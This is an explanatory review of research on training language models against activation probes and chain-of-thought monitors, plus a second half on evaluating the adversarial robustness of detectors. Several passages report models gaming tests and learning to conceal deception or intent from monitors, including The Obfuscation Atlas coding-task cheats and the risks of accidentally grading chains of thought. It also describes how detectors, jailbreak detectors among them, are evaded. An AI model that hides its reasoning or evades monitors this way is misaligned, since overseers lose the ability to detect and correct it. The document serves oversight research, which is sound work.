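*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) tested this kind of training on two models that readily answered harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which was never trained to refuse. The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it answers, to be more honest.

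For harmfulness, they fitted the probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public collection of labelled answers. For honesty, they used examples from Liars' Bench in which a model was either honest or deceptive on instruction. Each round of training then had four steps:

1. The model answers 16 prompts, half of them from the harmful or dishonest class.
2. The probes score every token of the answers.
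3. The researchers update the model to lower those scores.
4. They either leave the probes frozen or refit them to the labelled answers, using the updated model's activations.

The harmfulness runs lasted 50 rounds and the honesty runs 30. With *zₖ(hₜ)* as the score that probe *k* gives to the activations at token *t*, the model's loss was

$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\ 1+z_k(h_t)\big) + \beta\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

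A score above 0 indicates the unwanted property. A token that scores 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, and one that scores −1 or less adds nothing. The second term, *L*_KL, grows as the model's predictions on ordinary instructions move away from the original model's, which helps preserve its other abilities. No term rewards refusals or any other specific kind of good answer.

The simplest detector was a single linear probe (*K* = 1), which divides the activations with one flat boundary. The most complex one combined 16 probes that read non-linear features of the activations, and it counted a token as harmless only if the token was on the safe side of all 16 boundaries. The researchers call the safe region a polytope, the general term for a flat-sided shape.

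### Why frozen probes failed

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful help. The average score on StrongREJECT, which rates the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. Refitting the probes after each update substantially reduced harmfulness.

The frozen probes failed because the activations for harmful and harmless answers had moved in the same direction. Suppose harmful tokens score 2 on average and harmless ones −2. If every score falls by 3, the averages become −1 and −5. The typical harmful token now adds nothing to the loss, although the two groups are as far apart as before. Refitting moves the boundary back to halfway between the groups, so harmful tokens score about 2 again and add to the loss as they did before the shift.

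Refitting the probe therefore rewards answers whose activations resemble those the model *currently* has for harmless text, whereas a frozen probe rewards any activations on the safe side of an old boundary. The labelled answers are fixed, so the model cannot improve its score by rewriting them, but it can write less harmful answers of its own or blur its internal distinction between harmful and harmless text. Blurring that distinction would probably damage other abilities.

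By the end of training, the refitted linear probes had turned by up to about 90 degrees from their starting direction. Keeping the probe current with the model mattered, but fitting a new probe after each update worked about as well as adjusting the old one.

### Effects on behaviour and ability

The researchers measured honesty with 100 prompts from MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it has said it believes. Qwen3-14B was honest in 47% of cases before training. After training, it was honest in 63% with one linear probe, 70% with the non-linear polytope and 75% with a polytope of linear probes. These results are somewhat inflated because the researchers used MASK scores to choose which version of each model to report. The rise to 75% is too large for this selection to explain, but with 100 prompts the ranking of the three detectors could be due to chance.

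The non-linear polytope did better than the single probe on harmfulness for both models, including under two kinds of jailbreak. But the case for the more complicated detector is weak, because varying the number of probes in the polytope from 1 to 64 on Mistral hardly changed the trade-off between harmfulness and ability, and the single linear probe performed comparably.

The models kept most of their general ability, partly because the researchers considered only versions that kept at least 95% of the original model's average score across tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. On the knowledge test, the two Llama models trained with refitted probes rose from 61% to 62%, and the two Mistral models fell from 56% to 53%. The test had 285 questions, so either change could be noise.

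Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers seemed to comply but contained nothing usable, and a large share, particularly from Mistral, were broken text. A model can therefore score low on harmfulness because it stops making sense when asked for something dangerous. Tests of general ability would not show this because they use ordinary questions. The honesty runs did not have this problem, as Qwen3-14B stayed coherent and challenged false premises.

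Models trained with refitted probes were less vulnerable to having their refusal behaviour removed, presumably because they rarely refused in the first place. The procedure raised the StrongREJECT score of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the probe-trained models by between −0.03 and +0.07. The researchers do not claim that these models are secure, since none of the jailbreaks they tested was adapted to this form of training.

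### What fresh probes could still detect

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes and tested them on held-out labelled answers. The table shows the AUROC for the best layer of each model.

| Detector used in training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Harmful compliance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | High |
| Single probe, frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 | Still high |
| Single probe, refitted | 0.87 | 0.90 | Much lower |
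| Polytope, frozen | 0.85 | 0.87 | Still high |
| Polytope, refitted | 0.85 | 0.87 | Much lower |

The AUROC for honesty was 0.99 before training and 0.98 or 0.99 afterwards, so training against a probe had not removed the information a later probe would need. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, likewise found that retrained probes consistently recovered high accuracy.

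In the table, a fresh probe worked equally well whether or not harmful compliance had fallen, so a high AUROC does not show how the model behaves. The labelled answers came from BeaverTails, whereas a monitor has to judge what the trained model itself writes. The deception probes were already weak on MASK before training, with an AUROC of 0.73. Afterwards it was 0.72 or 0.69, so the trained model was about as hard to monitor for that kind of dishonesty as the original.

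### The case against training on a monitor

Many people in AI safety think that developers should never train a model against the detector that watches it. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers cite a 2025 essay in which Zvi Mowshowitz calls this "the most forbidden technique". The objection is that developers rely on the detector to find out whether training has gone wrong. If the model learns to conceal its misbehaviour, the developer loses that warning when it is needed, and may release the model because the alarms have stopped.

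The best-known evidence concerns the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they act or answer. A monitor, often another language model, can read it for signs of bad intentions. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that penalising flagged reasoning could hide a model's intent without ending the misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, this finding led the company to adopt a policy against grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

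In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken its policy. In some training runs, graders (models whose scores help set the reward) had access to the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects monitorability to decline if training puts strong enough pressure on the reasoning.

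Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the report it reviews, but explains why steady monitorability scores are not conclusive. The affected grader handled 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose that the model's reasoning mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those episodes, and that the grader penalized the reasoning only in those cases. That would be about 15 of every million training episodes (the review gives a figure ten times too high). The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and neither the grader's average scores nor the monitorability score would noticeably change.

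The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed evidence of this kind at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, the reasoning would probably reveal a plan to cause harm. The main loss would be evidence that the model was misaligned, and later models trained on its outputs might inherit the fault. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar mistakes by Anthropic. The most recent mistake exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function and affected three Claude models.

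In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the evidence developers should gather before continuing a training run. One recommended practice is to keep the model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

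This rule removes the most direct pressure on the reasoning, but Redwood's reviewer notes that rewarding a model's final outputs can also change its chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning and how far it can control what the reasoning contains, both indirect signs that a model may be hard to monitor. Better base models solved more problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

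Models can also learn to hide deception from detectors that read their activations rather than their written reasoning. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models against such detectors on programming tasks where the models could cheat by writing the expected test answers into the code. Some models stayed honest under this training, while others remained deceptive and learned to conceal it in one of two ways. So using probes instead of a monitor that reads text cannot alone explain the favourable results in Zurich and Tübingen.

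### What could explain the different results

The most important difference is probably that the programming tasks rewarded misbehaviour, because cheating helped a model to pass. Suppose that a model earns 1 for passing and loses 2 when the detector flags a cheat. A model that can pass only by cheating gets 0 if it is honest, −1 if the detector catches it and 1 if it cheats unnoticed. A larger penalty lowers the reward for detected cheating, but undetected cheating still earns more than honesty. In the harmfulness runs, nothing rewarded a harmful answer, so the models lost no reward by becoming harmless.

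It also matters how closely the detector's input is tied to the harm. Usable instructions for a weapon are harmful as text, and the probes read the activations for that same text. When an AI agent cheats, its actions do the harm, but a chain-of-thought monitor reads the reasoning that came before them, which can change while the actions stay the same.

The probes in the successful runs also had reliable labels, because people can usually judge from an answer whether it is harmful. To refit a monitor of reasoning in the same way, a developer would need to know what the model really intended in each example, which is much harder to establish.

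The training method may also matter. Wehner and Fritz found that probe-based training worked best with a preference method, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another and could even strengthen the signal that the probe reads. When they added the probe's score as a penalty during ordinary fine-tuning, the benefit was modest and the model partly evaded the probe. This is probably because preference training mainly teaches the model what to write, while a model can also lower a penalty calculated from its activations by changing those activations without changing what it writes.

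Finally, the amounts of training are very different. Fifty rounds of 16 answers, each up to 256 tokens long, total at most about 200,000 tokens. Redwood's reviewer guessed that the accidental grading could have affected up to 1.5 billion tokens of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training, roughly 7,000 times as many. The comparison is rough because a probe gives the model much more detailed feedback on each answer than a single reward does. Still, good behaviour after 50 rounds does not establish what would happen after 50,000 rounds or in a much larger model.

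Only the effect of refitting has been tested directly here, since the Zurich and Tübingen researchers varied it while keeping the models and data the same. To test how much the reward matters, someone could repeat their experiment with an added reward for harmful compliance and see whether refitted probes still change behaviour.

### Checks that separate change from concealment

The developer first needs a test of behaviour that does not depend on the detector. For code, this could be a set of hidden tests that a cheating solution would fail. For harmful requests, people or a separate judge model can check whether an answer gives usable help. The harmfulness runs used StrongREJECT for this check, which showed that the frozen probes had failed. The developer should also check that the answers make sense, so that broken text is not counted as good behaviour. A model that recognises a test may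 behave well only during the test, so OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track whether models notice they are being tested.

A second check uses detectors that had no part in training. They should differ from the training detector in more than their starting weights. If the training used a probe on one layer, the held-out detector could read the text or be a probe on another layer, trained on different examples. The developer also must not use the held-out detector to choose between versions of the model, because picking the lowest-scoring of 50 versions is a weak form of training against it.

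The third check is to fit a new probe to the trained model's activations, using labels from people or another source outside the training. The probe's AUROC on labelled text shows whether the activations still contain the information. The developer should then run it on the trained model's own answers, where it will disagree with the frozen probe if the activations have shifted but still contain the information.

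The table assumes that the score from the training detector has fallen and that the fresh probe had a high AUROC.

| Misbehaviour in independent tests | Flags from held-out detectors and fresh probes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Fall | Real change |
| Does not fall | Remain high | Concealment from the training detector only |
| Does not fall | Fall | Concealment that also works on other detectors |
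| Falls | Remain high | The model recognises the tests, or the detectors react to something harmless |

For the last row, a person has to read the flagged answers. In one case, the trained Llama model turned a dangerous request into a harmless dessert recipe, but a fresh probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in the answer.

Finding rare statements in a model's reasoning takes a larger sample. In Redwood's example, 0.1% of the affected episodes mention a dangerous goal, so a reviewer would have to read about 3,000 affected episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a mention. The developer has to take this sample from early in training and keep it, because the statements may be gone by the end.

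## Testing whether the improvement is real

A lower attack success rate after adversarial training does not prove that a detector recognises disguised inputs better. The detector may flag more inputs of every kind, or the test may have used only attacks that the training covered. Averaging the success rate over several attacks can make the second problem hard to see.

### When the attacker can choose

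The table below shows invented success rates (%) for three attacks against three versions of one detector, all with the same false positive rate.

| Training | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Average | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 80 | 75 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| A | 5 | 70 | 72 | 49 | 72 |
| A and B | 8 | 10 | 65 | 28 | 65 |

Training on attacks A and B reduces the average attack success rate from 75% to 28%. Before the training, an attacker who is free to choose would have used A and succeeded 80% of the time. After it, the same attacker will use C and succeed 65% of the time, so the training reduces this attacker's success rate by only 15 points.

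C is also the only held-out attack in the last row. Its success rate fell by five points, but with 200 test inputs for each version, a drop that small could easily be due to chance.

An attacker who can try all three attacks on each input will do at least as well as 65%. If A and B work only on inputs where C also works, the rate stays at 65%. If no two attacks work on the same input, it rises to 83%. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore recommend counting input by input:

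$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a}\,\mathbb{1}\big[\text{attack } a \text{ works on input } i\big]$$

Measuring how often each altered image fools a detector can give a very different result from counting the fakes that get through in at least one altered version. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 deepfake detectors, used two attacks to alter 2,000 fake images against each one, and tried the altered images on the other detectors. On average, one attack fooled a different detector 7.2% of the time and the other attack 19.5%. But when they counted a fake as missed if any altered version of it worked, the rate was 96.4%. It was still 64.5% after they left out images made on detectors that shared the target's network design or had been trained on all its fakes.

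Those two higher figures are upper limits, because a real attacker would not know in advance which version of an image would work. The detectors also had no defence and were already mediocre, with a mean AUROC of 0.753 on a mixture of fakes.

### An evaluation procedure

A fair test needs most of its decisions before training starts:

1. Write down the claim. State what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows about the detector, and which changes are in the capability set.
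2. Split the data by time and source. Train on earlier material and test on later material, and keep everything from one author, video or attack session on the same side.
3. Reserve at least one whole family of attacks for testing.
4. Train a matched baseline. Give it as many added examples, as much computation and as much tuning as the hardened detector.
5. Set the threshold of each detector to the same false positive rate on recent harmless inputs, then check the rate on a separate sample.
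6. Freeze the hardened detector and let an attacker who knows how it works adapt to it.
7. Repeat the training several times. Report clean performance beside robustness, with a separate figure for each attack and one for the best attack on each input.

Step 4 should include more than one baseline. Suppose the original detector catches 30% of attacked inputs, the same detector trained on more ordinary data catches 45%, and one trained on randomly changed inputs catches 50%. If adversarial training raises the figure to 70%, only the last 20 points come from using an attack to choose the changes.

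Repeated training matters because a single run can be lucky. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) reran a published jailbreak detector called MTK with about 50 random seeds for each of four chat models. The seed in the published settings ranked first by average AUROC for three of the models and second for the fourth. They draw no conclusion about how the published seeds were chosen. But a developer who compares the best of 50 hardened detectors with one ordinary detector will probably find an improvement even if hardening does nothing.

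### Why the false positive rate has to match

MTK's results also depend heavily on the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues first set it on 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. On harmless prompts from real users, the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. With Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve families of jailbreak, but 57.0% after they reset the threshold on real users' prompts.

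For one of the twelve families, detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A hardened detector with a false positive rate only two percentage points above its baseline could therefore appear much better even if hardening had barely improved it. This would not have been apparent from the AUROC, which was 0.942 for this family.

Averages across families can hide losses too. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of harmless and malicious examples. When the researchers put examples resembling the missed family into the bank, detection of that family on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.9% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change failed to help with the target family and reduced average detection of the others from 41.7% to 9.5%. (In both cases the comparison is with a bank that received the same number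 of ordinary malicious examples.)

### Altered attacks and new attacks

Some researchers use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for attacks nobody has seen. Zaro (2026) had planned to test network intrusion detectors this way in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*. As a check, Zaro also removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data and tested on that family. The two tests gave such different results that the difference became the subject of the study.

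The table shows the percentage of attacks that four detectors caught at a false positive rate of about 1%. Alterations could change a typical feature of an attack by up to roughly a factor of two, and the figure for altered attacks is for the most damaging kind of alteration. None of the detectors had adversarial training.

| Detector | Known attacks | Known attacks, altered | Families left out of training |
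|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0 | 99.7 | 76.2 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 100.0 | 99.7 | 40.2 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 90.9 | 25.8 |
| Transformer | 99.9 | 94.6 | 22.8 |

For the first two detectors, Zaro used an exact method that can prove that no permitted change will work, and it confirmed detection of at least 99.8% of the sampled attacks. A weak search for alterations therefore does not explain the gap for these detectors. They were robust around known attacks, but XGBoost still missed more than half of the unfamiliar ones. This weakness was not apparent from AUROC either. For unseen port scans, in which an intruder looks for open connections, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 but caught 10%.

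Holding out an attack family is an easy test if a close relative remains in the training data. All four detectors caught every unseen DDoS attack, a flood of traffic from many computers, probably because the training data still included similar floods from single computers. Chance also affected the results. The transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet traffic in one training run and none in the other four, though each run had only 221 examples to test on.

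Zaro's main results come from a random split, which puts records from one attack session in both training and test data. In a second version, three of the detectors were trained on the earliest 70% of each family and tested on the rest. The convolutional network then caught 80.3% of altered attacks instead of 90.9%, and false positive rates rose from 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. The gap between altered and unseen attacks remained, and it also appeared on a second set of network traffic, where it ranged from 16.5 points for the random forest to 67.9 for the convolutional network.

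Some detectors work well on attacks held out of their training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. It caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training, with no false alarms. All four families had the same goal, so the detector may have had a common feature to recognise. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a detector trained only on PGD images also remained strong against four other attacks, although one of them, MI-FGSM, is closely related to PGD.

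### A benchmark on deepfakes

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, a benchmark from January 2026, varies the images as well as the attack. Three researchers at Thales tested five detectors: Xception, UCF and RECCE, which look mainly at the picture itself, and SPSL and SRM, which also use its frequency content. They trained all five on FaceForensics++, which contains four kinds of fake, and split it by video so that frames from one video could not appear in both training and test data. They used a second collection, Celeb-DF-V2, only for testing. It contains a different kind of face swap.

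The three attacks were FGSM, PGD and FPBA. FPBA was designed for use against deepfake detectors and alters both pixels and frequencies. The researchers built each attack on one detector and tried it on all five. This gave four cases, depending on whether the attacked detector had the same design as the one used to build the attack and whether the images came from the familiar collection. The table shows attack success (%) before any adversarial training.

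| Attacker's detector | Images | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design | Familiar | 99.6 | 71.7 | 85.8 |
| Different design | Familiar | 89.8 | 56.5 | 59.9 |
| Same design | Unfamiliar | 65.1 | 48.4 | 45.5 |
| Different design | Unfamiliar | 66.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 |

The researchers then trained eleven hardened versions of each detector from scratch, with attacked images making up a fifth of the training set. When a version used several attacks, they shared that fifth equally. For the easiest case, in which the design was the same and the images were familiar, averaging the five detectors' results gives a real counterpart to the invented table:

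| Training | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 99.6 | 71.7 | 85.8 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 31.1 | 29.5 |
| FGSM | 50.6 | 0.4 | 43.4 |
| FPBA | 52.3 | 32.1 | 1.4 |
| All three | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Protection was nearly complete against the attack used in training and partial against the others, a better result than for attack C in the invented example. Performance on clean data barely changed. AUROC on FaceForensics++ was 95.4% without adversarial training and at least 94.3% with it, and on Celeb-DF-V2 it rose from 79.8% to between 81.7% and 82.9%.

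The results for robustness were different on unfamiliar images. The next table shows success averaged over the three attacks. "Several designs" means the training attacks came from several kinds of detector.

| Training | Same design, familiar images | Different design, familiar images | Same design, unfamiliar images | Different design, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
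| PGD | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| PGD, several designs | 16.1 | 14.4 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| FGSM | 31.5 | 37.1 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| FGSM, several designs | 31.0 | 25.1 | 58.8 | 55.7 |
| FPBA | 28.6 | 44.3 | 47.5 | 51.7 |
| FPBA, several designs | 32.2 | 25.9 | 49.5 | 48.9 |
| All three | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| All three, several designs | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

On familiar images, every kind of adversarial training helped, and training on attacks from several designs was especially useful when the attacker's detector differed from the defender's. On unfamiliar images, only training on FPBA alone reduced average attack success both when the two detectors differed and when they matched. Most of the other adversarially trained detectors were easier to fool than one with no adversarial training. The researchers suggest the detectors had overfitted to the traces attacks leave in one collection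 of images.

The benchmark also held out one attack at a time and trained on the other two. With the same design, the results were:

| Held-out attack | Familiar images: no attacks in training | Familiar images: other two in training | Unfamiliar images: no attacks in training | Unfamiliar images: other two in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6 | 29.7 | 65.1 | 68.1 |
| FGSM | 71.7 | 29.7 | 48.4 | 55.5 |
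| FPBA | 85.8 | 35.7 | 45.5 | 64.1 |

A developer who held out an attack but used only one collection of images would report a large gain against all three attacks. On the second collection, the same detectors did worse than before, especially against FPBA. Testing on a held-out attack therefore doesn't replace testing on a held-out source of data.

The benchmark's design limits what it can show. The researchers made all the test attacks on the original detectors and none on the hardened ones, so the 1.1% in the table measures resistance to attacks aimed at a detector's predecessor. The attacker's detectors were also all trained on FaceForensics++, so the "unfamiliar" columns do not describe an attacker who lacks the defender's training data. The comparison did not fix the false positive rate, so part of the apparent harm could come from a shift in scores that a new threshold would correct.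 Attack success also appears to include images that a detector would have got wrong anyway, and there would be many of those on Celeb-DF-V2.

Two of the paper's summary figures also need careful reading. The paper reports that PGD training cut attack success from 99.6% to 20.2%, but the first figure is for PGD alone and the second is an average over three attacks. The original detectors' average over those three attacks is 85.7%. The paper also reports that PGD training "mitigated" about 10% of attacks on unfamiliar images of the same design, although average success rose from 53.0% to 58.4%. Averaging relative changes can produce this discrepancy. If one attack's success falls from 20% to 10% and another's rises from 80% to 100%, the average relative reduction is 12.5%, but average success rises from 50% to 55%.

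### Letting the attacker go last

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of that defence. The paper compares a final adaptive attack to a model's test data. If the developer repairs the detector after seeing the result, that result no longer applies, and the attacker must attack the repaired version.

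The history of detectors for adversarial images shows why this order matters. By 2017, several groups had turned from trying to classify such images correctly to trying to detect them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detection methods from seven papers. They first used a strong attack designed without knowledge of the detector, and six methods already did much worse than previously believed. They then tailored an attack to each method and defeated all ten. Five had added no robustness, three had added a little, and two had helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

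One method trained a network to put adversarial images in a separate class. The network caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker did not know about the defence. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average.

The most resistant method switched off random parts of the network and checked whether its answer stayed the same. It still caught 60% of images from the first tailored attack. Carlini and Wagner investigated why their attack had failed, corrected it and reached a success rate of 98%. Had they stopped after one attempt, they would have credited the method with robustness that it did not have. (It did make attacks harder. On small colour photographs, the changes had to be about five times as large, though they were still invisible to people.)

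Language-model defences have had the same problem as defences for image classifiers. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that most of twelve published language-model defences failed under stronger adaptive testing.

Some newer work includes this kind of test. *Learning to Verify* (2026) sets each detector of adversarial images to reject 5% of clean inputs, then attacks each one using its own score. The paper's proposed detector did better than the alternatives, but a variant without the "signatures" that guide training had a higher AUROC under attack. A test with fixed attacks might not have revealed this.

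An adaptive attack can fail because the tester made a mistake, so Carlini and colleagues suggest checks on the attack. Its success rate should rise as the permitted change to the input grows, and eventually reach 100%. If doubling the length of the search changes the result, the search was too short. An attack with full access to the detector should succeed more often than one that uses only the detector's scores.

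Zaro's convolutional network fails the last check because an attack with access only to scores reduced detection to 90.9%, while PGD with full access reduced it only to 97.0%. PGD may have needed more than ten steps, or the difference may come from the samples, since the score-only test contained a larger share of the rarer attacks. Either way, the two neural detectors could be less robust than the table suggests. Lower robustness would narrow the gap with unseen families, but detection under attack would have to fall by at least 65 points to close it.

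### What no successes can show

Suppose that testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had a probability *p* of success, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, the basis for the earlier advice on random checks. If 300 attempts all fail, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1%, and an attacker who automates 10,000 attempts at that rate can expect about 100 successes. The same rule applies to false alarms. The detector of leaked instructions raised no false alarms in tests with about 1,000 harmless prompts each, but its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts.

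The attempts have to be independent, and in red-teaming they rarely are. If the 300 attempts were 30 wordings of each of ten ideas, and an idea either works in every wording or in none, the testers effectively made only ten attempts, and the upper limit is about 26%. The rule also covers only the kinds of attempts the testers made, so it doesn't limit how often an idea that none of them had could succeed. If a few attempts succeed, the developer can calculate an interval, as for the jailbreak vulnerabilities in Anthropic's classifiers.

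### Are real attackers this strong?

Many attackers are much weaker than an adaptive tester with full access. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that intruders cannot see the gradients of a network's detector and that outsiders should not be able to query it. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that any real intruder had ever used gradients to evade detection and who consider simple, blind changes the most practical attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports their wider conclusion as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published "real-world" cases and finds that academics carried out many of them without malice. It argues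 that defenders can often reduce the risk with measures outside machine learning.

This is a good reason not to spend a spam filter's whole budget on worst-case robustness, but a weaker reason to skip the adaptive test. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* notes that an attacker without gradients can make random changes and keep those that work. REPLICANT's agent usually succeeded using only the detector's labels. The lack of recorded cases is also hard to interpret, because a successful evasion raises no alarm.

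Passing a strong test is more informative than failing one. If a detector withstands a thorough attacker with full access, it should also withstand a weaker one limited to the same changes, but if it fails, the practical risk remains unknown. Carlini and colleagues thought it almost certain that a detector which fails against small numerical changes will also fail against more realistic attacks. The drift-adaptive malware detector described earlier is a counterexample for one realistic attack, MalGuise, which seldom defeated it although PGD always did.

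The right test therefore depends on what the developer wants to claim:

| Test | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Unaltered inputs from a later period and new sources | Ordinary performance will hold up in use |
| Fresh inputs altered by the training attacks | The detector resists those attacks in their old form |
| A held-out family of attacks | It may generalise to families that differ about as much |
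| Attacks built on other detectors | It resists attackers who have similar substitutes but no access |
| An adaptive attack with full knowledge | This tester could not beat it within the stated capability set |
| An exact search or proof | No permitted change works on the inputs tested |
| Confirmed attacks from actual use | It copes with current attackers whose attempts come to light |

Papers often confuse the second and third rows. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which presents another detector of adversarial images, avoids this by calling its result "multi-attack robustness" when one detector has trained on every attack in the test. To check for more general robustness, it trains a detector on attacks made with full access to the model and tests it on attacks made without full access, then does the reverse.
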